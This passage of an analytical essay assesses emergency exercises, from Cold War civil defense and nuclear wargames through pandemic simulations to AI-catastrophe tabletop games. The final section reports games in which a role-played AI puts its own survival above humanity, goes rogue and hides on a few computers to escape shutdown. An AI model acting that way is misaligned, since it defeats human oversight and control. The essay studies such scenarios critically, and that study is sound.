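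Findings about paperwork and powers were more reliable because officials could check them afterwards. The White House's *Emergency Action Papers* (1956) concluded that agencies should prepare emergency documents for the president in advance. During the 1955 exercise, Eisenhower had declared mock martial law across the country, and a Harvard law professor told Congress that the declaration did not withstand examination. Later exercises tested the government's new underground site at High Point in Virginia. In 1960, staff telephoned members of the National Security Council without notice and flew them there for a meeting, which the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* records.

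It is harder to credit the exercises with larger changes. Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists Operation Alert among the FCDA's achievements and says it exposed deficiencies and trained hundreds of thousands of workers. In 1958 Congress made civil defense a joint responsibility of the federal government and the states, but several outside studies had also recommended more federal authority. In December 1956 Peterson proposed a national shelter program that would cost about $32 billion, but the administration then asked for only $150 million for civil defense for the coming year, and Congress cut that to $39.3 million.

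The exercise may have affected Eisenhower most, and in the opposite way from what its organizers intended. The FCDA wanted to show that Americans could manage a nuclear attack. Two days after leaving Washington in 1955, Eisenhower told his cabinet that the ordinary processes of running the country "will simply not work" under the assumed conditions. The following January, he concluded from a report that the size of the Soviet stockpile would limit the damage more than American defenses would. Oakes infers that Eisenhower and his advisers had given up on managing a nuclear war, although the government kept promoting civil defense in public.

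### Plans as reassurance

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans of this kind "fantasy documents". Clarke argues that an organization responsible for a danger has to appear able to control it, even if nobody has relevant experience. In that case, planners liken the unfamiliar event to a familiar one, for example by treating an evacuation before a nuclear attack as a large hurricane evacuation. The resulting plan persuades the public, and often the planners themselves, that experts are in charge, so Clarke's argument does not require anyone to be lying.

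Clarke also studied the Alaskan oil industry's plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled somewhat more than that in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of the oil. No comparable event ever tested the plans for nuclear war.

Operation Alert fits Clarke's account in several ways. For the 1955 exercise, the White House press office ran a single news center in Richmond, Virginia, kept reporters away from the relocation sites and supplied them with approved material. Television executives suggested showing the government at work because viewers would find it "most reassuring". But the government also announced millions of imaginary deaths, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to calm people. The *New York Times* concluded from the exercise that a real attack would be "a holocaust that makes the imagination falter".

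Oakes makes a related argument that civil defense was either impossible or unnecessary. One official booklet advised washing off fallout in a hot shower, which requires a working water plant, open roads and employees who turn up. Oakes argues that the advice is useless without these, and that a society that still has them has already recovered. But a town two hundred miles downwind of the nearest explosion might have both running water and dangerous fallout, and its people would have good reason to stay in a cellar. Oakes's argument works best for the cities under the bombs, which were also the main subject of the FCDA's maps.

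Defenders can reply that the exercises exposed real faults, such as the missing presidential documents, and built lasting capacity. In *Vital Systems Security*, Collier and Lakoff (2015) trace the spread of techniques from nuclear preparedness to planning for natural disasters, pandemics and infrastructure failures. Yoshpe reports that local civil defense groups helped with rescue and relief after natural disasters in the 1950s.

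This argument partly justifies the spending, but it is weak support for the plans. An emergency radio network that helps after a flood might still fail when fifty cities need it at once. Yoshpe, who was sympathetic to civil defense, judged that after three decades the United States had "only a marginal" program. He mainly blamed neglect by presidents and Congress, while Clarke would expect any program for nuclear war to disappoint. Both explanations fit a program that had little money and was never used in a nuclear war.

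### Swiss shelters and British booklets

*From preparedness to risk* (Deville and Guggenheim, 2017) compares Switzerland and Britain, which both faced the danger of a nuclear war in Europe but invested very differently in civil defense. Both had the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as their record of nuclear attack. By 1951 Swiss law required shelters in new houses. By the 1970s there were places for about 70% of the population, and the civil protection service now tells recruits that there are places for around 95%, in some 360,000 mostly small private shelters and 2,300 large public ones.

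Like the FCDA, Swiss engineers had to assume how powerful the bomb would be, how high it would explode and how far away. Using such assumptions, Ernst Basler, the head of the shelter program, compared the population's chances with and without shelters and calculated that shelters costing about 1,000 francs per person would cut casualties to a tenth. The historian Silvia Berger Ziauddin calls this conclusion "near miraculous". The estimated reduction depends on the assumed attack and on people reaching the shelters in time, and it does not account for the likelihood of war.

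British governments relied mainly on nuclear deterrence. They disbanded the volunteer Civil Defence Corps in 1968 and kept protected headquarters for officials. In 1980 they published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told households how to build a refuge from doors and bags of earth. A national exercise that year, Square Leg, assumed an attack of about 200 megatons, which by one estimate would have killed more than half the population. The government canceled the next one, Hard Rock, in 1982 after many local councils refused to take part. Their refusal showed that the plans depended on cooperation that councils could withhold.

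Some of the contrast would be reasonable even if both countries agreed on the evidence. Britain had its own nuclear weapons and hosted American bases, so it could expect direct hits that a household shelter would not withstand. Neutral Switzerland could hope to suffer mostly from fallout, against which shelters work much better. The rest of the contrast came from politics and history. The Swiss already had a tradition of fortifying the Alps, and their voters approved the necessary constitutional change in 1959.

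Once built, the Swiss shelters also became a reason to keep planning for nuclear war. In the last decades of the century, both governments began to compare nuclear war with floods, epidemics and other hazards. Deville and Guggenheim found that the shelters made this shift difficult in Switzerland, partly because the comparison seemed to show that the network was unnecessary.

### Proud Prophet and Able Archer

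In June 1983 the Pentagon held Proud Prophet, a wargame for the people who would command a nuclear war. The political scientist Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, says that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff played in secret and that the players followed actual American plans. These included limited nuclear strikes meant to persuade the Soviet Union to stop fighting. The Soviet side replied with a massive attack, and the war escalated. Jones (2026) puts the simulated death toll at 500 million.

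Bracken claims that the game changed American strategy. In his account, officials dropped the idea of limited nuclear war and other risky plans, and the administration's language became milder. The evidence for this is thin. In the US Army War College's War Room, Jones notes that the official report on the game is heavily redacted and that what outsiders know comes mainly from Bracken's book, an interview with Phillip Karber and an article by William Langewiesche. Two of these three sources had a personal stake in the game's importance, including Karber, who helped create it. Bracken's 2012 book and Karber's 2022 interview also came long after the events.

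The timing doesn't show that the game changed strategy either. President Reagan spoke more gently of the Soviet Union from January 1984, but he had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he also saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. NATO kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe that November. The game may well have changed some participants' minds, but showing that it changed strategy would require better evidence, such as a document in which Weinberger cites the game as a reason for revising the plans.

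Proud Prophet's lesson that limited strikes would not stay limited came from a single game. Officials in the 26 earlier games that Reid Pauly studied mostly refused to use nuclear weapons. If Bracken is right that the 1983 players had to follow existing doctrine, the result is better evidence of a flaw in the doctrine than of what leaders would do.

Five months later, NATO held an exercise that may itself have been dangerous. Able Archer, from November 7 to 11, 1983, rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons at the end of an imaginary war. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, the declassified parts of a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board indicate that at least some Soviet leaders feared the exercise was a cover for a real attack. The board thought the United States might unintentionally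 have put relations on a "hair trigger", a phrase quoted in the Carnegie Corporation's *USSR Saw NATO Nuclear Exercise as a Real Threat* (2015). The National Security Archive, a research group that fought for years to have the report released, later publicized a disclosure that Soviet crews had loaded nuclear bombs onto several aircraft during the exercise.

Other historians think the danger is largely a myth. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses records from the former Warsaw Pact to argue that Soviet leaders recognized an annual exercise and did not expect an attack. Vojtech Mastny had reached a similar view in 2009. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the Soviet General Staff in 1983, later said he did not remember Able Archer, although he had considered NATO's autumn maneuvers dangerous.

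The loaded bombs are only moderate evidence of Soviet alarm. Commanders who feared an attack would probably have armed some aircraft, but so might commanders who thought one very unlikely and wanted to be safe. A local alert also doesn't show what the leaders in Moscow believed. It does show that real weapons were made ready during the exercise, which is a hazard even if nobody intended to use them. If an American officer had responded with an alert of his own, he could have given the Soviets a better reason for fear.

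Even a slight risk of this kind can outweigh what an exercise teaches. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and an exercise would improve the response enough to save one in every thousand people who would otherwise die. The exercise would save lives on average only if it added less than about 1 in 100,000 to the chance of war that year. Organizers can reduce the danger by announcing an exercise in advance and leaving out its most alarming parts, but those may be the parts they most need to rehearse.

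### A war that never came

Planners could test some pieces of civil defense without a war. In 1953 and 1955 the US government exploded atomic bombs near furnished houses in Nevada and filmed the damage, which gave direct evidence about blast and shelters. Hospitals could time an evacuation, and lawyers could read the emergency orders. Nobody could test whether frightened people would follow instructions, or whether relief would come from cities that had been bombed themselves. The exercises' critics were also making claims about a war that never happened. Clarke's view that the plans would have failed is plausible but unconfirmed.

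Some defenders of civil defense count the absence of nuclear war as evidence that it worked. Eisenhower argued that preparedness could "powerfully deter aggression itself" when he ordered federal departments to join the 1955 exercise (American Presidency Project, *Memorandum to Federal Agencies Directing Participation in a National Civil Defense Exercise*, 1955). Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1% without civil defense and 0.9% with it. The chance of avoiding nuclear war from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 would be about 66% without civil defense and 68% with it. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so those 42 years of peace are very weak evidence that civil defense deterred war.

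The outcome also can't show whether Swiss officials were right to pay for shelters or British officials were right to save the money. A shelter that nobody needed was not necessarily a waste, any more than a fire extinguisher is in a house that never burns. Whether it was worth 1,000 francs depends on how likely war was when the Swiss built it, and on how many people it would have saved. Close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are some evidence of how likely war was, but not of how many people a shelter would have saved.

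## Pandemic exercises and the pandemic that followed

Pandemic planners, unlike nuclear planners, eventually faced the kind of event they had prepared for. American and British officials repeatedly simulated epidemics in the two decades before COVID-19, and their surviving reports can be compared with what happened from January 2020. The comparison is harder to interpret than Kesten Green's test of role-plays, because the exercises used other diseases and officials had time to fix the faults they found. A warning that officials acted on would look less accurate afterwards than one they ignored.

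### Dark Winter

On June 22 and 23, 2001, twelve prominent Americans met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for Dark Winter, an exercise in which they played a National Security Council facing a smallpox attack. The sponsors were the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security and an Oklahoma City institute for the prevention of terrorism. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, former CIA director James Woolsey played his old role, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. More than a hundred observers watched.

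The players met three times to cover two weeks of the epidemic. At the first meeting, they heard about roughly 50 known or suspected cases in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania, where attackers had released the virus in shopping malls (Barrett, 2006, *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*). Keating wanted vaccine within 72 hours for all 3.5 million people in his state, according to Pitt Med, but the country had 12 million doses for 280 million people. The players chose ring vaccination, in which health workers isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. They also sent an aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf because their briefings contained hints that Iraq was responsible.

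By the sixth day there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, and shops were running out of food. The players argued over whether the president or the governors should command the National Guard. The attorney general told Nunn that the question "got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. By the thirteenth day there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and at least 1,000 deaths. The disease had reached ten other countries in Barrett's account and 15 in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002). The vaccine had run out, and no more would arrive for at least four weeks. The game ended after briefers told the players to expect 30,000 infections in the second generation of cases, with each later generation ten times the size of the one before.

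Lakoff points out that no decision available to the players could have prevented disaster. The collapse is therefore not evidence of how well they governed, although their argument over the National Guard may be.

### Why the designers chose Yugoslavia

To decide how many people each patient would infect, the designers examined 34 European outbreaks from 1958 to 1973 and modeled the game on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. According to Lakoff, they chose it because its rate of spread would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. They assumed that three grams of virus would infect 3,000 people, that each of them would infect ten more, and that 30% of patients would die.

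The real outbreak was more erratic. A pilgrim brought the virus to Kosovo from the Middle East without falling ill. Barrett reports that the pilgrim probably infected 11 people, but none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household. Later, doctors mistook one man's smallpox for a reaction to penicillin, and he infected 38 people. Kosovo had 5% of Yugoslavia's population but 71% of the cases. It also had few clinics, and as many as 30% of its people were unvaccinated. Barrett objects that the players heard none of this history, so they had little reason to ask where Americans lacked basic health care.

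Other records suggest slower spread. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The median initial patient infected two people, and the median outbreak had four cases in all. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five infections per patient as plausible for historic smallpox. Vaccination and control measures kept some of these numbers low. *Vaccination and Clinical Severity* cites an estimate of 6.85 infections per patient in a population with no immunity. The 20% immunity assumed in Dark Winter would reduce that to about 5.5.

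The differences grow with each round of transmission. Starting from 3,000 infections, the second round would produce 12,000 new cases if each case infected 2 people, about 90,000 if each infected 5.5, and 300,000 if each infected 10. *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* adds that nobody knows how fast smallpox would spread in a developed country today, partly because many modern buildings recirculate air.

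Assuming that each patient infects ten others is defensible for the first generation of cases. Bhatnagar and colleagues found a median of 12 infections per initial patient in outbreaks where most later patients caught smallpox in a hospital, and doctors in 2001 might well have missed the first cases. But health workers controlled all 30 outbreaks that the researchers could study in detail, generally by isolating patients and using ring vaccination. That record does not support assuming tenfold growth in every later generation.

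The vaccine shortage depends much less on the assumed rate of spread. Yugoslavia vaccinated about 18 million people to stop an outbreak of 175 cases, using more doses than the United States owned in 2001. A frightened American public might have used up the stock even if the virus had spread slowly. But officials could have discovered the shortage without an exercise, by counting the doses.

### The vaccine campaign

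The organizers turned Dark Winter into a briefing, with a video of simulated news reports. At a House hearing that July, the chairman asked his staff how the players had brought the epidemic under control, and learned that they hadn't. One of the designers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on September 20, nine days after the September 11 attacks. Over the following weeks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened 17 others.

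Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. In November 2001 the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, enough, with its other supplies, for every American. Foley (2017), in *A Nation Unprepared*, attributes the spending increase to both Dark Winter and the anthrax letters.

The order of events suggests that the attacks mattered more than the exercise. Congress made no comparable increase in the eleven weeks between Dark Winter and September 11. The government had also ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. Dark Winter may have influenced what the money bought, since much of the new effort went into smallpox even though the letters carried anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. But Donald Henderson, who had been warning about smallpox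 for years, took charge of the health department's new preparedness office in November 2001, and he could have won the case for smallpox preparedness without an exercise.

In December 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate people against smallpox before any attack with the virus. About 500,000 health workers would volunteer first, followed by as many as 10 million other health and emergency workers. In June, the government's vaccine advisers had recommended vaccinating only about 20,000 people, but they raised this to about 500,000 in October.

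By the end of 2003, only 39,213 civilians had received the vaccine, or 8% of the number planned for the first stage. Among roughly the first 38,000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 100 serious adverse events, including 85 hospitalizations and three deaths. There were 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or its lining, which doctors had not expected from the historical data. The vaccine did not necessarily cause all the serious adverse events, but at the same rate there would have been about 1,300 among 500,000 people. The armed forces, which could order their members to take part, had vaccinated about 450,000 people by the end of May 2003.

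Health workers thus had to weigh a measured risk from the vaccine against an imagined risk of attack, and most declined vaccination. No smallpox attack came, and American inspectors found no stocks of biological weapons in Iraq, the country hinted at in Dark Winter's briefings. This doesn't prove that the health workers were right, since a small chance of a smallpox epidemic could justify some harm from vaccination.

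### Cygnus and Alice

British officials held a three-day influenza exercise called Cygnus in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, mostly from their usual offices, by telephone and email. They included staff from 13 government departments, six prisons and eight of the local forums that coordinate emergency services. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the scenario, up to half the population would catch the disease, and between 200,000 and 400,000 people would die.

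Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), which the agency completed in 2017, concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some organizations had no written plan and relied on staff memories of the 2009 swine flu. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could support them. Specialists who advised one local forum would have had to advise several at once in a real pandemic. The agency also found a weakness in the exercise itself. When players discussed mass burials and which patients to refuse treatment, they had no evidence for their assumptions about how the public would react.

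Cygnus began in the seventh week of the simulated response, when the disease had already spread widely, so the players never faced the early choices about borders, testing and tracing. In 2020, the government stopped most community testing at the end of the sixth week after the first confirmed British cases on January 31, and ordered people to stay at home in the eighth. The government explained that it had not designed Cygnus to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

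Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, came closer to those choices. Its scenario was an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on twelve actions, including a plan to expand testing, a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation, and a briefing paper on South Korea.

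The *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which the former judge Heather Hallett chairs, describes what happened to those actions. The health department never assigned them to anyone. It did not complete the South Korean paper or the planning for quarantine, and no one in the department or Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together to ask how Britain might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

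### Crimson Contagion and Event 201

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. A timetable from the City of Chicago (2019) lists a tabletop exercise for HHS staff, another for Chicago and Illinois, a seminar for federal agencies and states, and a final exercise from August 13 to 16 with companies and local governments. In the scenario, H7N9 bird flu had begun to spread between people. The expected toll was 110 million Americans ill and 586,000 dead, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation.

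Officials finished the exercise unsure who was in charge. HHS's draft *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) records that two federal plans did not set out how the government would be organized if HHS led the response. The government had no money set aside for a severe influenza pandemic, and states did not know whether they could divert existing federal grants to one. State officials and hospitals also struggled to find out what equipment was available. The final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19.

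On October 18, 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201 in New York. Fifteen players from business, government and public health advised the world on an imaginary coronavirus that had spread from bats to pigs and then to people in Brazil. In the scenario, the virus killed 65 million people in 18 months. The players discussed travel restrictions, scarce medical supplies, failing businesses and false information. The organizers recommended that governments and companies cooperate more closely, including by building larger stockpiles and fighting misinformation together.

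When a real coronavirus appeared about two months later, some people took Event 201 for a prediction or evidence of a plot. The Johns Hopkins center replied in January 2020 that it had made no prediction. The exercise's designers took the idea of a dangerous coronavirus from the record, modeling theirs largely on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which had spread to many countries in 2003. Many of the same researchers had been involved in Dark Winter and in another smallpox exercise in 2005, and the center had run an exercise about an engineered virus in 2018. With four imaginary pandemics, it is less surprising that one resembled the next real one.

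### The findings beside the events

The table compares findings and assumptions from Cygnus, Alice, Crimson Contagion and Event 201 with what happened.

| Result | In the exercises | During COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | Cygnus: social care might not be able to support patients moved out of hospitals | English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month, many without a test |
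| Borne out | Crimson Contagion: unclear who would lead the federal response | Leadership passed from HHS to a White House task force, and FEMA took over coordination in March 2020 |
| Borne out | Crimson Contagion: confusion over equipment | States bid against one another for masks and ventilators |
| Borne out | Event 201: false information would hamper the response | False claims about the virus, treatments and vaccines spread widely |
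| Wrong | Event 201: no vaccine within a year | Britain authorized one less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome |
| Wrong | Cygnus: a severe pandemic would spread through up to half the population | Restrictions and changes in behavior repeatedly reduced transmission before vaccines arrived |
| Not played | Keeping most people at home for months | Britain had three national lockdowns in England alone |
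| Not played | Testing and tracing millions of people | Britain built its system during the emergency |
| Not played | New variants | Alpha, Delta and Omicron each caused new waves |
| Left undone | Cygnus: 22 lessons | 14 were incomplete in June 2020 |
| Left undone | Alice: a study of South Korea and a quarantine plan | Officials had neither when the pandemic began |

Most of the findings that held up concerned gaps in plans or capacity, which are among the easiest things for an exercise to establish. Some were also very general. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, an analysis of reports from 2016 to 2019, reports that poor coordination, weak community engagement and inadequate infection control were common before COVID-19 and caused trouble again during it. These problems occur in almost any large emergency, so someone who had never seen an exercise could have listed them.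 The Cygnus finding about social care was more specific and deserves more credit.

The errors came mainly from the designers' assumptions. Cygnus could not show whether people would stay at home for months, because its designers had not included a request to do so. Event 201 included 65 million deaths because its designers had chosen a very lethal and contagious virus, while Hallett estimates that COVID-19 has caused about 22 million more deaths than normal. Crimson Contagion's 586,000 deaths look closer to the American count, which passed that number in May 2021, but the count later exceeded a million and the designers had imagined a different virus.

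The government and the inquiry describe the follow-up to Cygnus differently. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says officials accepted all 22 recommendations and had "taken forward" action on each. BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that only eight were complete by June 2020, which agrees with Hallett's count of 14 incomplete. Both accounts can be true, because officials could have started work on every recommendation without finishing them all.

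One of the finished items, a draft influenza bill, was useful. Officials wrote it after Cygnus showed that they might need temporary changes to many laws. They adapted it in March 2020, and Parliament passed it as the Coronavirus Act in less than a week. The act helped retired doctors and nurses return to work and simplified the registration of deaths. Ministers relied on a 1984 public health law for the lockdown itself.

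Other work stopped when officials moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board responsible for the Cygnus lessons did not meet for a year from November 2018. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had left Britain better prepared, because the government had hired about 15,000 people whom it could redeploy. Hallett accepts that Yellowhammer had benefits, but notes that the work on Cygnus was already badly behind schedule.

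### "The wrong pandemic"

Hallett's main criticism is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". From 2014 to 2019, the government's risk assessments contained two infectious disease scenarios. One was an influenza pandemic that would infect half the population and kill at least 750,000 people. The other was a new infectious disease, based on SARS, that in the 2014 and 2019 versions would infect 2,000 people and kill 200. Planners assumed they could contain the small outbreak by tracing contacts, but they did not plan to stop the large one. COVID-19 was as widespread as the influenza scenario, but for a time some of the measures meant for the smaller outbreak could be used against it.

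The assumption that a pandemic could not be stopped may have done more harm than the choice to plan for influenza, since an influenza plan with mass testing and quarantine would have been of some use against a coronavirus. In February 2017, after Cygnus, a committee of ministers asked officials to consider keeping nonessential workers at home and to study "more radical measures" against transmission. Officials left both out of their work plan, and the committee never met again.

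For years the risk assessments also referred to a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but never received it, and was not convinced that it had existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, replied that planners could not prepare for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Her objection has some force, especially since an inquiry can easily identify the missing scenario once the disease has arrived. Hallett agrees that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But Britain already held many exercises, so adding one on a pandemic caused by a new respiratory virus would have been a modest step, and scientists had already warned about coronaviruses.

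Other countries also practiced mainly for influenza. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests, as a question for research, that this focus may have shaped what decision-makers expected and left them unprepared for another virus. If so, rehearsing one disaster can make people neglect others, as well as making the rehearsed one seem more likely. But officials who had held no exercises might have been just as surprised.

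South Korea and Taiwan responded much faster, and both had recently suffered real outbreaks. After MERS, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. At a one-day exercise, British officials heard about South Korea's MERS outbreak, but they did not finish the briefing paper. South Korea and Britain differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that an outbreak can lead a government to spend money when an exercise with similar lessons does not.

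### Pegasus

Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a report published within three months of each. The government held Exercise Pegasus in 2025, after a preparatory tabletop exercise called Solaris. According to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, feedback from 17 local forums in Solaris listed inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources among the obstacles to a response.

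Pegasus involved thousands of people from every part of the United Kingdom. Parallel Parliament (2025) gives the dates as September 18, October 9 and October 30, with one day each for the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease. The designers chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Unlike the Cygnus players, participants had to respond to a disease other than influenza and to do so from the beginning of the outbreak.

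Few results from Pegasus have been published so far. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and a report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Early findings went into the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. National Health Executive lists some of its measures, including a draft law for all kinds of pandemic, services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory supplies. These measures address gaps from 2020, but they also follow from the inquiry and from COVID-19 itself. Until the full report appears, outsiders can't tell which measures Pegasus prompted or how well the participants did.

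### What past pandemics told planners

Planners could estimate the frequency of pandemics from the historical record, without any exercise. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Three events in 100 years is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.8% a year. Even so, 3% a year is a 26% chance over a decade, which was enough to justify preparing.

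The rate depends on what counts as a pandemic. Hallett's table of past outbreaks includes a fourth influenza pandemic, in 1977, and AIDS, which has killed about 40 million people. Counting all five would raise the estimate to 5% a year.

Hancock's briefing put the 3% beside the worst-case figure of 750,000 deaths, but the 3% is the chance of any influenza pandemic, not just one that severe. Multiplying the two gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year in Britain, which is far too high. The three pandemics that officials had counted killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain, or roughly 2,700 a year over the century. Adjusting for population growth would raise that somewhat, but not to anywhere near 22,500.

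Officials learned from Cygnus that hospitals planned to send patients to care homes that might not be able to look after them. They could not have learned this from counts of past pandemics. By 2017 they had both the counts and the findings from Cygnus.

Planners made less use of the outbreaks that had stopped short of a pandemic. SARS killed 774 people and MERS had killed several hundred by 2019, and planners took the size of SARS as a guide to the worst that a new disease could do, although their scientific advisers had warned that the likelihood and impact of anything larger could not be estimated. An analyst who treated SARS as a precursor, as nuclear regulators treat a partial failure at a reactor, would have asked what had stopped it. One important reason was that people with SARS rarely spread it before they had symptoms, so health workers could find and isolate them in time. That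 would not work against a related virus that spread before symptoms appeared, and the published studies of SARS contained all the information needed to design an exercise around such a virus.

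## Exercises and staged tests for AI catastrophes

Designers of a pandemic exercise can look up how earlier diseases spread, but AI exercises usually explore systems more capable than any that exist, so their designers have to invent the AI's abilities and behavior. Many organizations have run such exercises anyway. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND alone has run hundreds of simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at every intellectual task.

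### A race to build advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about competition between the United States, China and technology companies. In 2019 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere turned it from a free-form role-play into a game with fixed teams and rules. Two teams play governments and two play companies. In each turn, every team chooses two actions of any kind, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's work, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. Teams commit without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then decides what happens. The technology at the top of the chart is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

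In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues look back on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or policy, or were training to do so.

Teams often stole AI systems and research secrets from one another. Companies often assured governments that they cared about safety while neglecting it in private. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories. Games that went well almost always involved cooperation between rivals.

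The designers built some of these patterns into the game. Companies outpaced governments in most games, but the designers had set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The result partly reflects the players' choices, since they could have acted sooner. But the designers also deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, although they now think the faster pace was closer to what happened. A die roll usually settled the ending, even when the teams had agreed to slow down and nobody had cheated, so the share of games that ended well would be weak evidence about the real chances of a good outcome.

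The records are also thin. The facilitators, who had helped create the game, wrote the paper largely from memory. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, so a pattern that appeared in every documented game could have been missing from the other 26. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that the facilitators regularly compared notes, so their recollections are not independent.

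The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. When they played the Chinese government, they tended to prioritize AI safety, and the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. But none of the games took place in China, so the finding describes how mostly Western players imagine Chinese leaders. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

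The facilitators also say that running the games made them much more worried that a race could lead to war. This resembles Robert Levine's concern that people who experience a scenario will come to see it as probable. The facilitators may be right about the danger, but the games are not evidence of how often real governments would start a war. They are better evidence of how informed Western players tend to behave under these rules, since the same behavior recurred across many groups.

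### Playing against a superintelligence

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and soon surpass human abilities. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when writing it. It has also run exercises in which AI advances at the speed the scenario describes.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one crisis simulation. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he describes a dozen players around a conference table, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler's character was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

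*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another game based on the scenario, in which the AI obviously went rogue and the players had every server in the world unplugged. That took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed afterwards that it would find a way to regain power, so they had lost. But nobody played out the AI's recovery, so the defeat was only the players' judgment of what a superintelligence could do with a few computers. It gives people who doubt that it could do much no reason to change their minds. The delay is more informative. Engineers could investigate whether shutting down the world's servers would take months, and if it would, a government can't count on doing it in a day.

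The outcome can also depend on the attitudes organizers assign to the players. One participant in two such games found the humans won easily when the American government was unusually worried about AI and led an agreement to pause development. When China was the worried government, the AIs won easily, because China had little to offer an unwilling United States. The comparison suggests an explanation, but two games with different players can't show how much of the difference came from the change of country.

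The scenario and the exercises don't confirm each other either. The early exercises influenced the scenario, which then set the pace of later exercises, so the two share many assumptions. If they are wrong about how fast AI can improve itself, more games at the same pace won't reveal the mistake. At most, the games show that a sequence of events is possible if the AI could have the abilities the designers gave it.

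### RAND's rogue agents

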